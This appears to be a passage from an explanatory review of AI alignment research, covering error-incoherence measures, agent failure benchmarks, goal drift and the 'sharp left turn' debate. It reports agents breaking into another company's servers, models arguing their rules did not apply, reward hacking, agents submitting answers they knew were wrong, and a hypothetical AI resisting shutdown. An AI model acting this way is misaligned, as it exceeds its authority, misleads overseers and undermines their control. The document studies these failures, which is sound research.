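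If the agents' reasoning mentioned the limits, ignorance of them does not explain the Hugging Face attack. The Claude case is harder to classify. If the model simply misjudged whether its targets were real, it lacked skill. But it may have been looking for a reason to continue, like the constitution-trained models that argued their rules did not apply. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training that rewards rule-breaking could have contributed to both incidents. If so, the reward was partly at fault, and neither incident is a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

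People are much more likely to notice competent failures than incompetent ones. An agent that breaks into another company's servers makes the news, while one that loses track of its task and gives up may leave only an error log. Researchers therefore cannot tell from reported incidents which kind of failure is more common, or whether the gap between skill and good conduct will widen in more capable systems. To find out, they would have to record every failure over a fixed set of tasks and repeat each task, since an agent that exceeds its authority once may not do so again under the same conditions. Even then, they could miss some bad goals, because an agent that tries to break into a server but gets the command wrong may look merely incompetent.

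## Do failures on long tasks come from wrong goals or from inconsistency?

An agent that fails a task may succeed, or fail differently, on another run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues used this variation to classify errors. They reasoned that a system with the wrong goal should fail in the same way every time, whereas a "hot mess" should fail unpredictably. Their measure requires a known right answer and many runs of the same task.

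Suppose Alice asks her assistant to arrange a video call, and researchers run the same request many times. They score a run 1 if the assistant arranges the call and 0 if it books a restaurant, so the target is 1. The error is the average squared distance between the scores and the target. It splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average score and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual scores and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

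error-incoherence = variance / error

| Share of runs with a video call | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

An assistant that always books a restaurant instead of arranging the call has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that arranges the call in half its runs has an error-incoherence of 0.5. With a single pass-or-fail outcome, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so the most reliable assistant in the table also has the highest error-incoherence.

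The measure is more informative when researchers combine many outcomes. For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded whether an agent's code passed each of several automatic tests. Two agents could both pass half the tests on average but have different error-incoherence. An agent that always passes the same half has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that passes each test in half its runs has an error-incoherence of 0.5.

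Even a value of 0 doesn't prove that an agent did the same thing each time, because an agent whose code was broken in a different way in every run and never passed a test would also get 0. Multiple-choice questions capture some of this variation. Measured with squared errors, error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1/3 for a model that picks at random among three wrong answers.

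### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their results therefore don't cover the most capable current models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They ran each task at least 30 times.

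The researchers sorted the questions by how much reasoning the models wrote, and the software repairs by how many actions the agents took. Error-incoherence rose with length in all these tasks. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection in almost every run. Some safety questions were open-ended and had no right answer, so the researchers converted the answers into vectors. These answers generally varied more when the reasoning was longer.

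Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. The team found the same for software repairs when it split the runs by number of actions.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so errors became less consistent, although this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but the errors of Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better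 than model size did.

The paper also includes an earlier survey by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. These are the impressions of 11 people, and the question about coherence combined several ideas, such as having a single fixed goal and not undermining oneself.

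Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged *E* of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/*E* and bias stayed the same. For example, if bias squared and variance are both 0.25, averaging four answers reduces variance to 0.0625 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Exam answers are easy to average, but an agent that has deleted a database cannot undo the deletion by averaging that run with others.

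Settings that allowed more reasoning also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily cause inconsistent answers. A model that spontaneously reasons for longer than usual may already be struggling.

### The synthetic optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, an algorithm that searches for the best value of some function. They wanted to know whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue that objective reliably. The function was

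f(x) = ½ (x - b)<sup>T</sup> A (x - b).

Here *x* is a position given by four numbers, *b* is the lowest point of the function, and the matrix *A* determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. The function curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, like a long, narrow valley. The researchers ran a standard optimiser from 20,000 random starting points and trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position.

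In the test, each model started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps from each. Every step began where the model's previous step had ended, so mistakes could accumulate. Bias was the distance from the models' average endpoint to *b*, and variance was the spread of the endpoints around that average. (Both used a measure of distance based on *A*.)

As models grew larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to maintain long, coherent sequences of actions. If so, the larger models' remaining errors came mainly from pursuing the right objective unreliably.

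But these models had no wrong objective to learn. Every training example led towards the same lowest point, so the experiment lacked the proxy that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. It shows how well models imitate an optimiser with an unambiguous objective, but not which objective they would learn if two fitted the training data, as in the coin game.

The variance in this experiment also differs from inconsistency between repeated runs. The models always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so they would have followed the same path each time from the same starting point, and the variance came from differences between starting points. Suppose a model starts equally often on either side of the lowest point and always stops one unit short of it. Its endpoints average out to the lowest point, so it has zero bias and all its error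 counts as variance, although it makes the same mistake every time. Some of the variance in the larger models may therefore reflect a consistent lack of skill.

### Does the ratio measure misalignment?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post accompanying the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online post by RobertM, argues that the experiments do not support such conclusions about highly capable systems.

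One objection is that error-incoherence doesn't measure the size of the error. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error comes from variance, but this doesn't show that it wouldn't pursue harmful goals. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has perfectly consistent errors. One co-author replied that error-incoherence is a measure of what errors are like, and that the error rate already covers how common they are. He also thought a model with mostly inconsistent errors was safer, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to follow the same plan across time and across copies.

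This reply is persuasive for harms that take many coordinated steps. It is less reassuring when a single action is enough, as in the nuclear example. The assistant in the last row of the table fails in only 1 run in 100, but if each failure were a meltdown, it would not be safe just because its failures were rare and unpredictable.

RobertM also objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a wrong goal. The small models in the optimiser experiment had high bias because they couldn't follow the path to the lowest point, and nothing suggests they had a different goal. The author replied that a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way, and that a lack of ability could cause one.

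On that definition, bias measures a tendency to get things wrong, so it helps predict whether a failure will happen again. But it doesn't separate the two axes of Mikulik's graph. An agent that always runs past the coin and one that always falls into the same pit both have high bias when researchers score them on coins. To distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, researchers need other evidence, such as the agents' scores on a proxy or the agents-and-devices test.

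Inconsistent results don't rule out wrong goals. A system might choose a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it competently. A commenter who defended the paper thought such a system would be unstable, because a system that so easily adopts a new goal in each run might also lose its goal during a long task. Another commenter pointed out that even a perfectly skilled player with a single goal would vary its moves in rock-paper-scissors, because the best strategy is to choose at random.

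Other readers questioned the effect of reasoning length. One thought it was obvious, since people and machines make more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason for wrong goals to become more common. But more mistakes don't necessarily increase the share of error that comes from variance. That share can rise if an agent starts to fail occasionally on tests it used to pass every time, but it can fall if the agent stops passing tests it used to pass occasionally.

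Comparing runs of the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but the link between length and inconsistency could still come from how the question is built. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer chain can justify more. Longer runs would then give more varied answers whatever model was answering. The link would still be real, but we would learn less from it about how models fail.

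The paper's theoretical argument is also weak. The paper says that systems which optimise a fixed objective occupy "measure zero" in the space of all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one. RobertM replied that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet training reliably produces those. The author agreed, and said his point was that every such property takes work to achieve. But this is as true of pursuing the right goal as of pursuing any goal consistently, so it gives no reason to expect one to fail before the other.

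### What the authors changed

In a comment on RobertM's post, a co-author accepted that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The measure doesn't cover how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single run resemble one another. He also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

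The revised blog post mostly uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. It calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original called them "evidence". A new paragraph explains that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. In the abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Hägele and colleagues say that the effect of model size depends on the task and the experiment. They kept the prediction that failures will look more like industrial accidents.

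Even if that prediction is right, consistent pursuit of bad objectives could remain a problem. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts that roughly correspond to inner and outer misalignment. They believe the outer part was negligible in their tasks because the objective, a correct exam answer or a passed test, was what they wanted. When designers specify the objective badly, Hägele and colleagues expect the outer part to dominate as models become more capable and the other errors shrink. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward.

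### How agents fail

Researchers can also read records of failed tasks and sort the failures by what went wrong. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for help when a task lacks necessary information. They added three to five problems to each of 300 database and software tasks, such as a missing number, an ambiguous word or two contradictory instructions. For example, a database question might ask about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about those problems.

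Agents often discovered these problems only after starting work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 per cent of them when it could explore the database and 11 per cent when it could see only the task description.

Agents could usually do the tasks when they had all the information from the start. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 91 per cent of database tasks in at least one of three attempts, but it solved fewer than 40 per cent when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86 per cent to about 5 per cent. On software tasks, all four models tested did badly when they had to ask.

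A language model then classified more than 3,600 failure records under tool use, logic and alignment. Each model family had characteristic failures:

- **GPT models** usually acted confidently on false beliefs. On database tasks, 73 to 93 per cent of their tool-use failures came from calling the right tool with the wrong settings.
- **Claude Opus 4.6** often noticed that something was wrong. In 45 per cent of its alignment failures, its reasoning recognised that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway.
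- **Gemini 3.1 Pro** often had trouble judging its own database solutions. When it could ask for help, it left far fewer actions unfinished but made more errors in the actions it took.

Trinh and colleagues interpret these patterns as stable properties of the models, but a stable type of failure doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. An agent that repeatedly guesses what "quick" means may have the goal of answering the user's question but fail to detect that it needs more information. Like the errors of the small models in the optimiser experiment, its errors could have high bias because it lacks a skill.

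Trinh and colleagues improved this skill in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by using reinforcement learning to reward relevant questions and slightly penalize irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of questions to ask about databases.

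Some agents identify a problem and then carry on as if they had solved it. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studied this behaviour in programming agents. In one task, an agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influenced which others, knowing that nothing influenced a variable called U. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing to U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the rule, but it reversed the arrows without investigating why the analysis had gone wrong, and it failed the task.

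Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this pattern in 44 runs by a Qwen3.5 agent. Claude flagged 16 runs, of which 15 failed (94 per cent). Of the other 28, 13 failed (46 per cent). Three of the flagged runs were examples in Claude's instructions, but removing them barely changed the result.

The evidence from a second model, Gemma 4, was weaker. Among 43 runs by a Gemma 4 agent, 75 per cent of flagged runs failed, compared with 55 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of the 43 runs contained no written reasoning for the judge to examine. Counting words such as "but", "however" and "wait" also predicted failure well. Of the 16 Qwen runs with the most such words, 14 failed, compared with 15 of the 16 that the judge flagged.

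Pandya and colleagues claim only that the judge's flags predict failure, not that the judge correctly identifies the pattern as they define it. They connect some cases to reward hacking, because the agent satisfies a superficial requirement while recognising that something deeper is wrong. But an agent may also carry on because it doesn't know how to fix the problem. Researchers could use the prompting test to check which explanation applies, by restarting a flagged run just before the mistake and telling the agent to resolve the contradiction first.

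### Goal drift

An agent may also start with the right goal and gradually stop following it, which researchers call goal drift. In 2025, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal at the start of a long task and then pressured them towards competing goals. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the task.

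Goal drift can combine inconsistency with a wrong goal. Suppose Alice's assistant is planning a long series of meetings within her budget. Each decision carries a 1 per cent chance that it forgets the budget and chooses the most luxurious restaurants from then on.

| Decisions made | Runs still following the budget | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05 |

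Early on, the few failures look random. After 300 decisions, the assistant is pursuing luxury in nearly every run, so the failure looks systematic. The assistant picked up the wrong goal by chance in each run, but then pursued it competently. Measuring both early and late in a run is necessary to see how the failure began and where it was heading.

In this example, error-incoherence falls as the task gets longer, the opposite of what Hägele and colleagues found. The two results don't conflict, because the exam questions and software repairs in that study did not push the models towards a particular competing goal. How errors change over a long task may depend on whether the environment contains such a goal.

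### Is a long task a distribution shift?

A long task can take an agent into situations unlike those in its training. In the optimiser experiment, the models trained on positions that a correct optimiser had reached, but in the test they had to continue from positions that their own mistakes had produced. Similarly, a programming agent may have to work with files it has damaged or with a long record of its own failed attempts.

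But a task's length is different from its unfamiliarity. A long repair to a common type of program may contain little that is new to a language model, and a one-line request in an unfamiliar form may be very different from its training data. Equally familiar tasks can also differ in difficulty, since a hard science question may need more reasoning than an easy one even if the model has seen many like both.

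None of these studies measured how far an agent's situation had moved from its training data. Hägele and colleagues counted reasoning tokens, actions and steps. Trinh and colleagues compared complete tasks with versions that had missing information, which is closer to a controlled shift, but they didn't know how often incomplete instructions appeared in each model's training data. Outside researchers usually can't find this out for commercial models because companies don't publish the training data. In the optimiser experiment, the researchers generated all the data themselves, so they could have calculated how far each model strayed from the training paths and checked whether its errors grew with that distance. However, they reported errors only by number of steps and model size.

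## Will capabilities generalise further than alignment in much more capable systems?

A programming agent that damages files and then has to work with them has caused a small distribution shift for itself. A much more capable system could cause a far larger one by inventing technologies and ideas that didn't exist during its training. Some researchers expect such a system's capabilities to carry over and its alignment to fail, while others expect its alignment to carry over at least as well as its capabilities. They can't yet test such a system, so they argue from how learning works, human history and the behaviour of weaker systems.

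### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. He predicts that some team will eventually build an AI whose capabilities generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would need no specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution selecting for rocket engineers. He calls this the sharp left turn and expects the system's alignment to prove shallow at the same moment.

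Soares has in mind a level of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees don't. The system would not have to redesign itself. Humans can't redesign their own brains, but they use machines to fly higher and faster than any other animal and to carry heavier loads.

He illustrates the prediction with an imaginary company called OpenMind. It trains an AI in many video games and simulations until the AI pursues goals described in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and avoids strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. The AI also answers moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. After the turn, the AI keeps what it learned about avoiding wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. But it begins to resist shutdown, because it can achieve little once it is switched off.

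Victoria Krakovna and colleagues later separated this threat model into three claims: that capabilities will generalise to many domains, that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and that people will be unable to intervene. Any of these could be false while the others are true. For instance, if capabilities generalise over several years, developers might see alignment failing and have time to repair it.

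### Why skills might carry over better than values

Soares compares general competence to a well that systems slide into, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work. But these lessons are compatible with almost any goal, since an engineer who wants to build a bridge and a saboteur who wants to destroy it need much the same physics. Learning them therefore doesn't determine a system's goal, and no similar well draws that goal towards what the designers want.

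An optimist might answer that the designers' target is wide, since a system doesn't need a subtle grasp of ethics to work out that people would object to it killing everyone. In a follow-up post the same year, Soares agrees that some goals are easier to describe than others, but replies that developers would still need a way to make such a goal govern the system's behaviour, which a simple description doesn't provide.

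His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), argues that false beliefs get corrected because predictions based on them fail, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in every training situation and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Developers can correct a system that acts on bad values by training it on human preferences, if the raters notice the bad behaviour. But if the raters prefer flattery to an honest answer, their feedback trains the system to flatter.

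*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, develops both arguments. It points out that training can make a system more capable even when developers get the details wrong. Suppose they mean to train a model on weather records but accidentally use Spanish Wikipedia. The model will be worse at reciting weather data than they hoped, but it may still know more and reason better than before. Mistakes matter more in alignment training. If the ratings reward agreeableness more than sincerity, for example, the model learns to be agreeable.

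Good values may even lower a system's training score. The essay describes a hypothetical AI with something like human empathy that pauses during training to consider whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its time. An AI with stranger motives that just solved the problems would score higher, so training would favour it.

Some of this is reward misspecification rather than a failure to generalise, and the essay accepts that the problem also exists within the training distribution. There is some evidence that the target is wider than the essay suggests, since Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI also helped in situations the documents didn't cover. But their model was far too weak to undergo anything like a sharp left turn.

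The essay's other main argument is that capable systems fix their skills but not their values. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. When it uses such an answer to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, so it looks for the error and learns to distrust its first guess. Now suppose flawed ratings have taught a model to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this desire, but the desire doesn't make any calculation fail. Whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values, and it might decide to drop the niceness instead.

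People show the same difference. Adrenaline helped their ancestors escape tigers but can ruin a maths exam, so nervous students try to stay calm. Sexual desire helped those ancestors reproduce, but people who use contraception don't usually regard their desire as a fault to correct.

A model could also have the goal of holding the values its trainers intended. It would then treat a mismatch as an error, like a wrong logarithm. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts this but argues that developers would first have to instil that goal and make it strong enough to override the model's other goals. If they could make it robust, they would not need to get every value right, but the model's alignment would then depend entirely on that goal.

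### Where the new skills come from

Soares also considers an objection that he attributes, perhaps inaccurately, to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. Each training step adjusts a system according to how well it did what its developers value. If they could measure this perfectly, each step would make the system slightly more capable and slightly better aligned, and they could continue training until it was both.

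He answers that many of the system's skills will not come from training steps. Much of what modern humans can do is stored in textbooks and culture, not in their genes. Likewise, an AI might discover better ways of thinking while it works, and each discovery might help it make the next. It would gain skill this way without anyone checking what happened to its goals.

This answer also bears on a proposal to monitor a system's thoughts with a second network trained to report what the first one knows. Soares compares the proposal to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scans might be easy to interpret until one species invented language and abstract mathematics, and then become nearly useless when they mattered most. If the second network became capable enough to keep up with the first, developers would have to make sure it kept reporting honestly.

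The disagreement is therefore partly about where capabilities will come from. If nearly all of them come from training that developers control, Hebbar's objection is strong, although Soares grants him, for the sake of argument, a perfect measure of value, which nobody has. If systems acquire most of their capabilities after training, good behaviour in training is much weaker evidence of how they will behave later.

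Soares says a better technical understanding of intelligence would change his mind if it undermined his picture of a well. So would a system that passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify the thresholds in advance. He would not be persuaded by a language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, because he expects systems to improve on such measures before the turn anyway. He concedes that this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now may see no convincing evidence until it is too late.

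### The analogy with human evolution

Soares's main historical example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how successfully an individual passes on its genes through its own offspring and its relatives. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and in their environment this served fitness well. Human capabilities later generalised well enough for people to reach the Moon, and humans became clever enough to understand fitness and pursue it directly, but it never became their goal. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

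Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that human capabilities jumped because humans began to hand down knowledge through culture, which got around a peculiar inefficiency in evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and they change very slowly.

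Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, by his estimate culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

AI developers don't leave a comparable reserve unused. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they delete. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with much more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so finding a way to reuse that work would not produce a sudden leap.

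According to Pope, developers would have to do three things to repeat evolution's jump for the same reasons:

1. build a learning process inside another learning process, with an inner training objective that doesn't mention human values
2. give the inner process about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer one
3. let the inner process run without supervision or intervention.

He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. If one manufacturer's cars explode for that reason, other manufacturers learn nothing about their own.

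Pope also denies that people who use condoms are an example of a trained system meeting a new environment. Each person's brain learns afresh from birth, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. Because the comparison involves training a policy again rather than giving it new inputs, it doesn't directly test robustness.

### Ev's surprise

Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he tells a different story to keep what he thinks is right in the analogy. In it, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns and innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until it works, and leaves. In 2025 she returns and finds ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception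 and drugs that people take to suppress the appetite she gave them.

In this version, the genome corresponds to the code developers write, including the reward function, and a human lifetime corresponds to training. The drives still work as Ev designed them, but people have used what they learned to create options she never considered, and the drives now lead to behaviour she did not foresee. Developers who carefully design an AI's drives could be surprised in the same way.

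Byrnes also thinks that Pope explains only part of the human jump, because people must not only pass on ideas quickly but also tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones. A commenter on Pope's post wrote that culture might explain how modern human behaviour began, but that capabilities seem to have jumped again once enough behaviourally modern humans were together. The commenter suspected that this had more to do with human intelligence in general.

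Other writers deny that evolution failed to align humans. As Byrnes summarises them, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that humans haven't gone extinct, that most still want children, and that their descendants may one day spread through the galaxy. On this view, Ev, who stands for evolution imagined as a designer, should be fairly pleased. Byrnes replies that it depends on what she wanted. If people replaced their DNA with a molecule that couldn't cause cancer, she might be delighted or horrified, and her original design doesn't determine which.

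A commenter on his post noted that many of the original drives have survived enormous changes. People still try hard to avoid injury, although they now worry about cars instead of predators. The commenter expected the same of an AI whose training strongly and repeatedly discouraged killing humans. It might do strange things after the turn, but it probably would not kill everyone for raw materials.

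The story supports a weaker conclusion than Soares's. It gives a reason to expect surprises when a system transforms its own circumstances, but not to expect the system to lose every value its designers cared about. The story also retains the third of Pope's conditions, since Ev left humans unsupervised for 100,000 years, whereas developers could check on their systems more often.

### Would existing alignment techniques survive?

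Pope describes two ways that rapid progress could still happen. AI systems could take over more of the research that improves AI, or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful skills. He expects both to produce smaller jumps than culture did, and he thinks researchers can study both with existing systems.

To judge whether alignment would keep up, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability. The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide a model's training. The advances include better rules for choosing a model's size and ways to let a model look up documents. Across all 88 pairings, he expects no advance to interfere catastrophically with a technique. For example, adding document lookup might require engineers to adjust the settings of their feedback training, but would not make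 that training useless. His main exception is interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because new network designs may need new tools.

This claim is unusually easy to check, because researchers can pick a technique and an advance at random, combine them, and measure whether the technique works less well. Frequent serious failures would count against Pope more strongly than frequent successes would count against Soares. Most of the advances on the list make training cheaper or more stable, and none of them lets a system acquire new sciences by itself.

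Pope is more worried about systems that refine their own training data. Models get their values mostly from data, so a model that repeatedly trains on its own output could drift far from human values. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Emergent misalignment, which researchers described two years after he wrote, is an exception to this pattern. He also doubts that a system could get far in a new field without collecting new data from it.

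Byrnes strongly disagrees with this last point. He argues that some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, because they are better at judging which ideas make sense and which experiments are worth doing. Much of the necessary data may already exist in papers that nobody has analysed properly. If he is right, counting an AI's experiments would greatly underestimate how far it had moved beyond human knowledge.

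### The case that alignment generalises further

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite of Soares's claim. He starts from a remark in a paper on training language models from human feedback. Such training often uses a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, to improve a policy, which produces the answers. The paper conjectured that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy, and Millidge gives five reasons to expect a similar pattern more widely.

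He first notes that a reward model is often just a small component on top of a large language model, and that developers can train it with relatively little effort. He also thinks language models judge whether conduct is ethical about as well as people do. But the component can be small only because the large model beneath it already represents so much about the world. Its success shows that human ratings are easy to predict from those representations, but not that the ratings capture what people value.

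He also argues that uncertainty is easier to handle for values than for skills. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and avoid it, but learning how to achieve something requires exploring in the right way. Like a deliberate stop, this caution works only if the system recognises that it is uncertain, and it can make the system miss good outcomes when nothing is wrong.

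Millidge's third reason is that judging something is generally easier than producing it. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding those two factors from 8,051, and checking a mathematical proof is easier than discovering one. He thinks the same holds for outcomes, since people can easily say whether an imagined situation would be good but often can't bring it about.

This comparison is weaker when the judge can't see the whole outcome. A patient can tell whether a new drug relieves pain today, but not whether it will cause cancer in 20 years. Judging also becomes harder when something is searching for the judge's mistakes, as Millidge acknowledges. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is terrible but gets the top score from a reward model. A policy that considers ten plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan. One that considers a million will find about 100 of them,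 and may well choose one because of its score. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but the more capable policy is much more likely to choose a terrible plan.

His fourth reason is that almost all human problems come from people not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Byrnes gives an example that doesn't fit this well. Some researchers work on dangerous viruses in ways that he considers far too risky for the likely benefits, and governments often fund the work. They could stop, but in his view they lack good judgement about what to do.

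Finally, Millidge observes that young children know what they want and object when things go wrong, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they can get what they want. But a child can know what she wants without wanting what her parents want, and alignment requires an AI to want what its designers intend. The coin agent would easily have recognised the end of the level as its goal, although its designers meant it to collect the coin.

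All five reasons rest on a claim about how language models learn. People write constantly about what they value, so a model that learns to predict human writing also has to learn about human values. Millidge concludes that models learn values almost automatically, while acting effectively over long periods in an unpredictable world is hard. In 2024 he could cite how badly AI agents did at this. That evidence is weaker now, since agents later broke into another company's servers during an evaluation.

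His conclusion is mostly about whether systems will understand human values, while Soares's is about what they will pursue. Both could be right about the same system, because it might predict people's judgements accurately in every new situation but use the predictions for some other purpose. Baines and colleagues' model, for instance, retained knowledge of its charter's rules after it had learned to put profit first.

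On Mikulik's graph, an accurate model of human values counts as a skill. It helps alignment only if the system uses it to choose its actions. Millidge recognises part of this gap between modelling values and acting on them. He considers it trivial to make an agent that chooses actions by predicting their consequences plan for a given set of values. But he says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly from learned habit, and he doesn't claim to know which values developers should choose.

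If a model's ratings became unreliable on new kinds of plans that it could still carry out, that would be evidence against his claim about judgement. A model that rated the plans correctly and carried out the bad ones anyway would show that good judgement does not guarantee alignment, but it would not be evidence against his claim.

### Robust motives and unsupervised learning

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking what each assumes. He begins with the optimists' strongest intuition, that people have preferences about things nobody can do yet. He opposes making a super-plague, for example, even though he doesn't know how to make one. So if developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences can guide it in areas where its skills exceed the developers', and it can ask when it is unsure.

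This works if the AI is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient. Pessimists doubt that its motivation will survive repeated changes in its ideas and options. The number of changes depends on how much it learns by itself.

Byrnes describes open-ended learning as a loop of generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can judge for themselves which ideas are coherent. The loop works on any subject that makes sense, so skills carry over to the new circumstances it creates, but there is no equally reliable way to tell whether those circumstances are good.

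The combinations of his two conditions lead to different expectations:

| | People check each new step | The system learns alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust motivation** | Alignment extends to new situations, and people can clarify what they want | Alignment may extend just as far, but nobody corrects the remaining errors |
| **Shallow motivation** | Failures appear one at a time, and people may be able to repair them | Skills are likely to outlast alignment |

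In early 2025, Byrnes judged that no publicly available model ran the whole loop to any significant degree. Models could generate ideas and often judge them, but they could not permanently revise what they knew, as a scientist does when abandoning a refuted theory. He joked that this judgement might already be out of date.

Many optimists expect people to remain involved at nearly every step, as they are when they use a chatbot. Whenever the AI and its user discover something, the user can decide what she thinks of it. Byrnes agrees that this is safe but doesn't expect it to last, because he thinks people will eventually build systems that can make discoveries without human involvement. He sees this as a particular problem for plans to have AI make alignment research ten times faster. He thinks only a system of that kind could do so, and developers would need to align it before it could help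 them.

Another hope is that a well-motivated system could learn freely without reconsidering its motives. A system designing proteins, for example, would look for better ways to think about proteins, not for new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes reports that Soares is pessimistic about this. Soares argues that such learning requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reinterpret its goals. Holden Karnofsky disagreed in a 2023 debate with Soares. Byrnes considers such learning neither safe by default nor doomed, and says the outcome may depend on training details that nobody yet knows.

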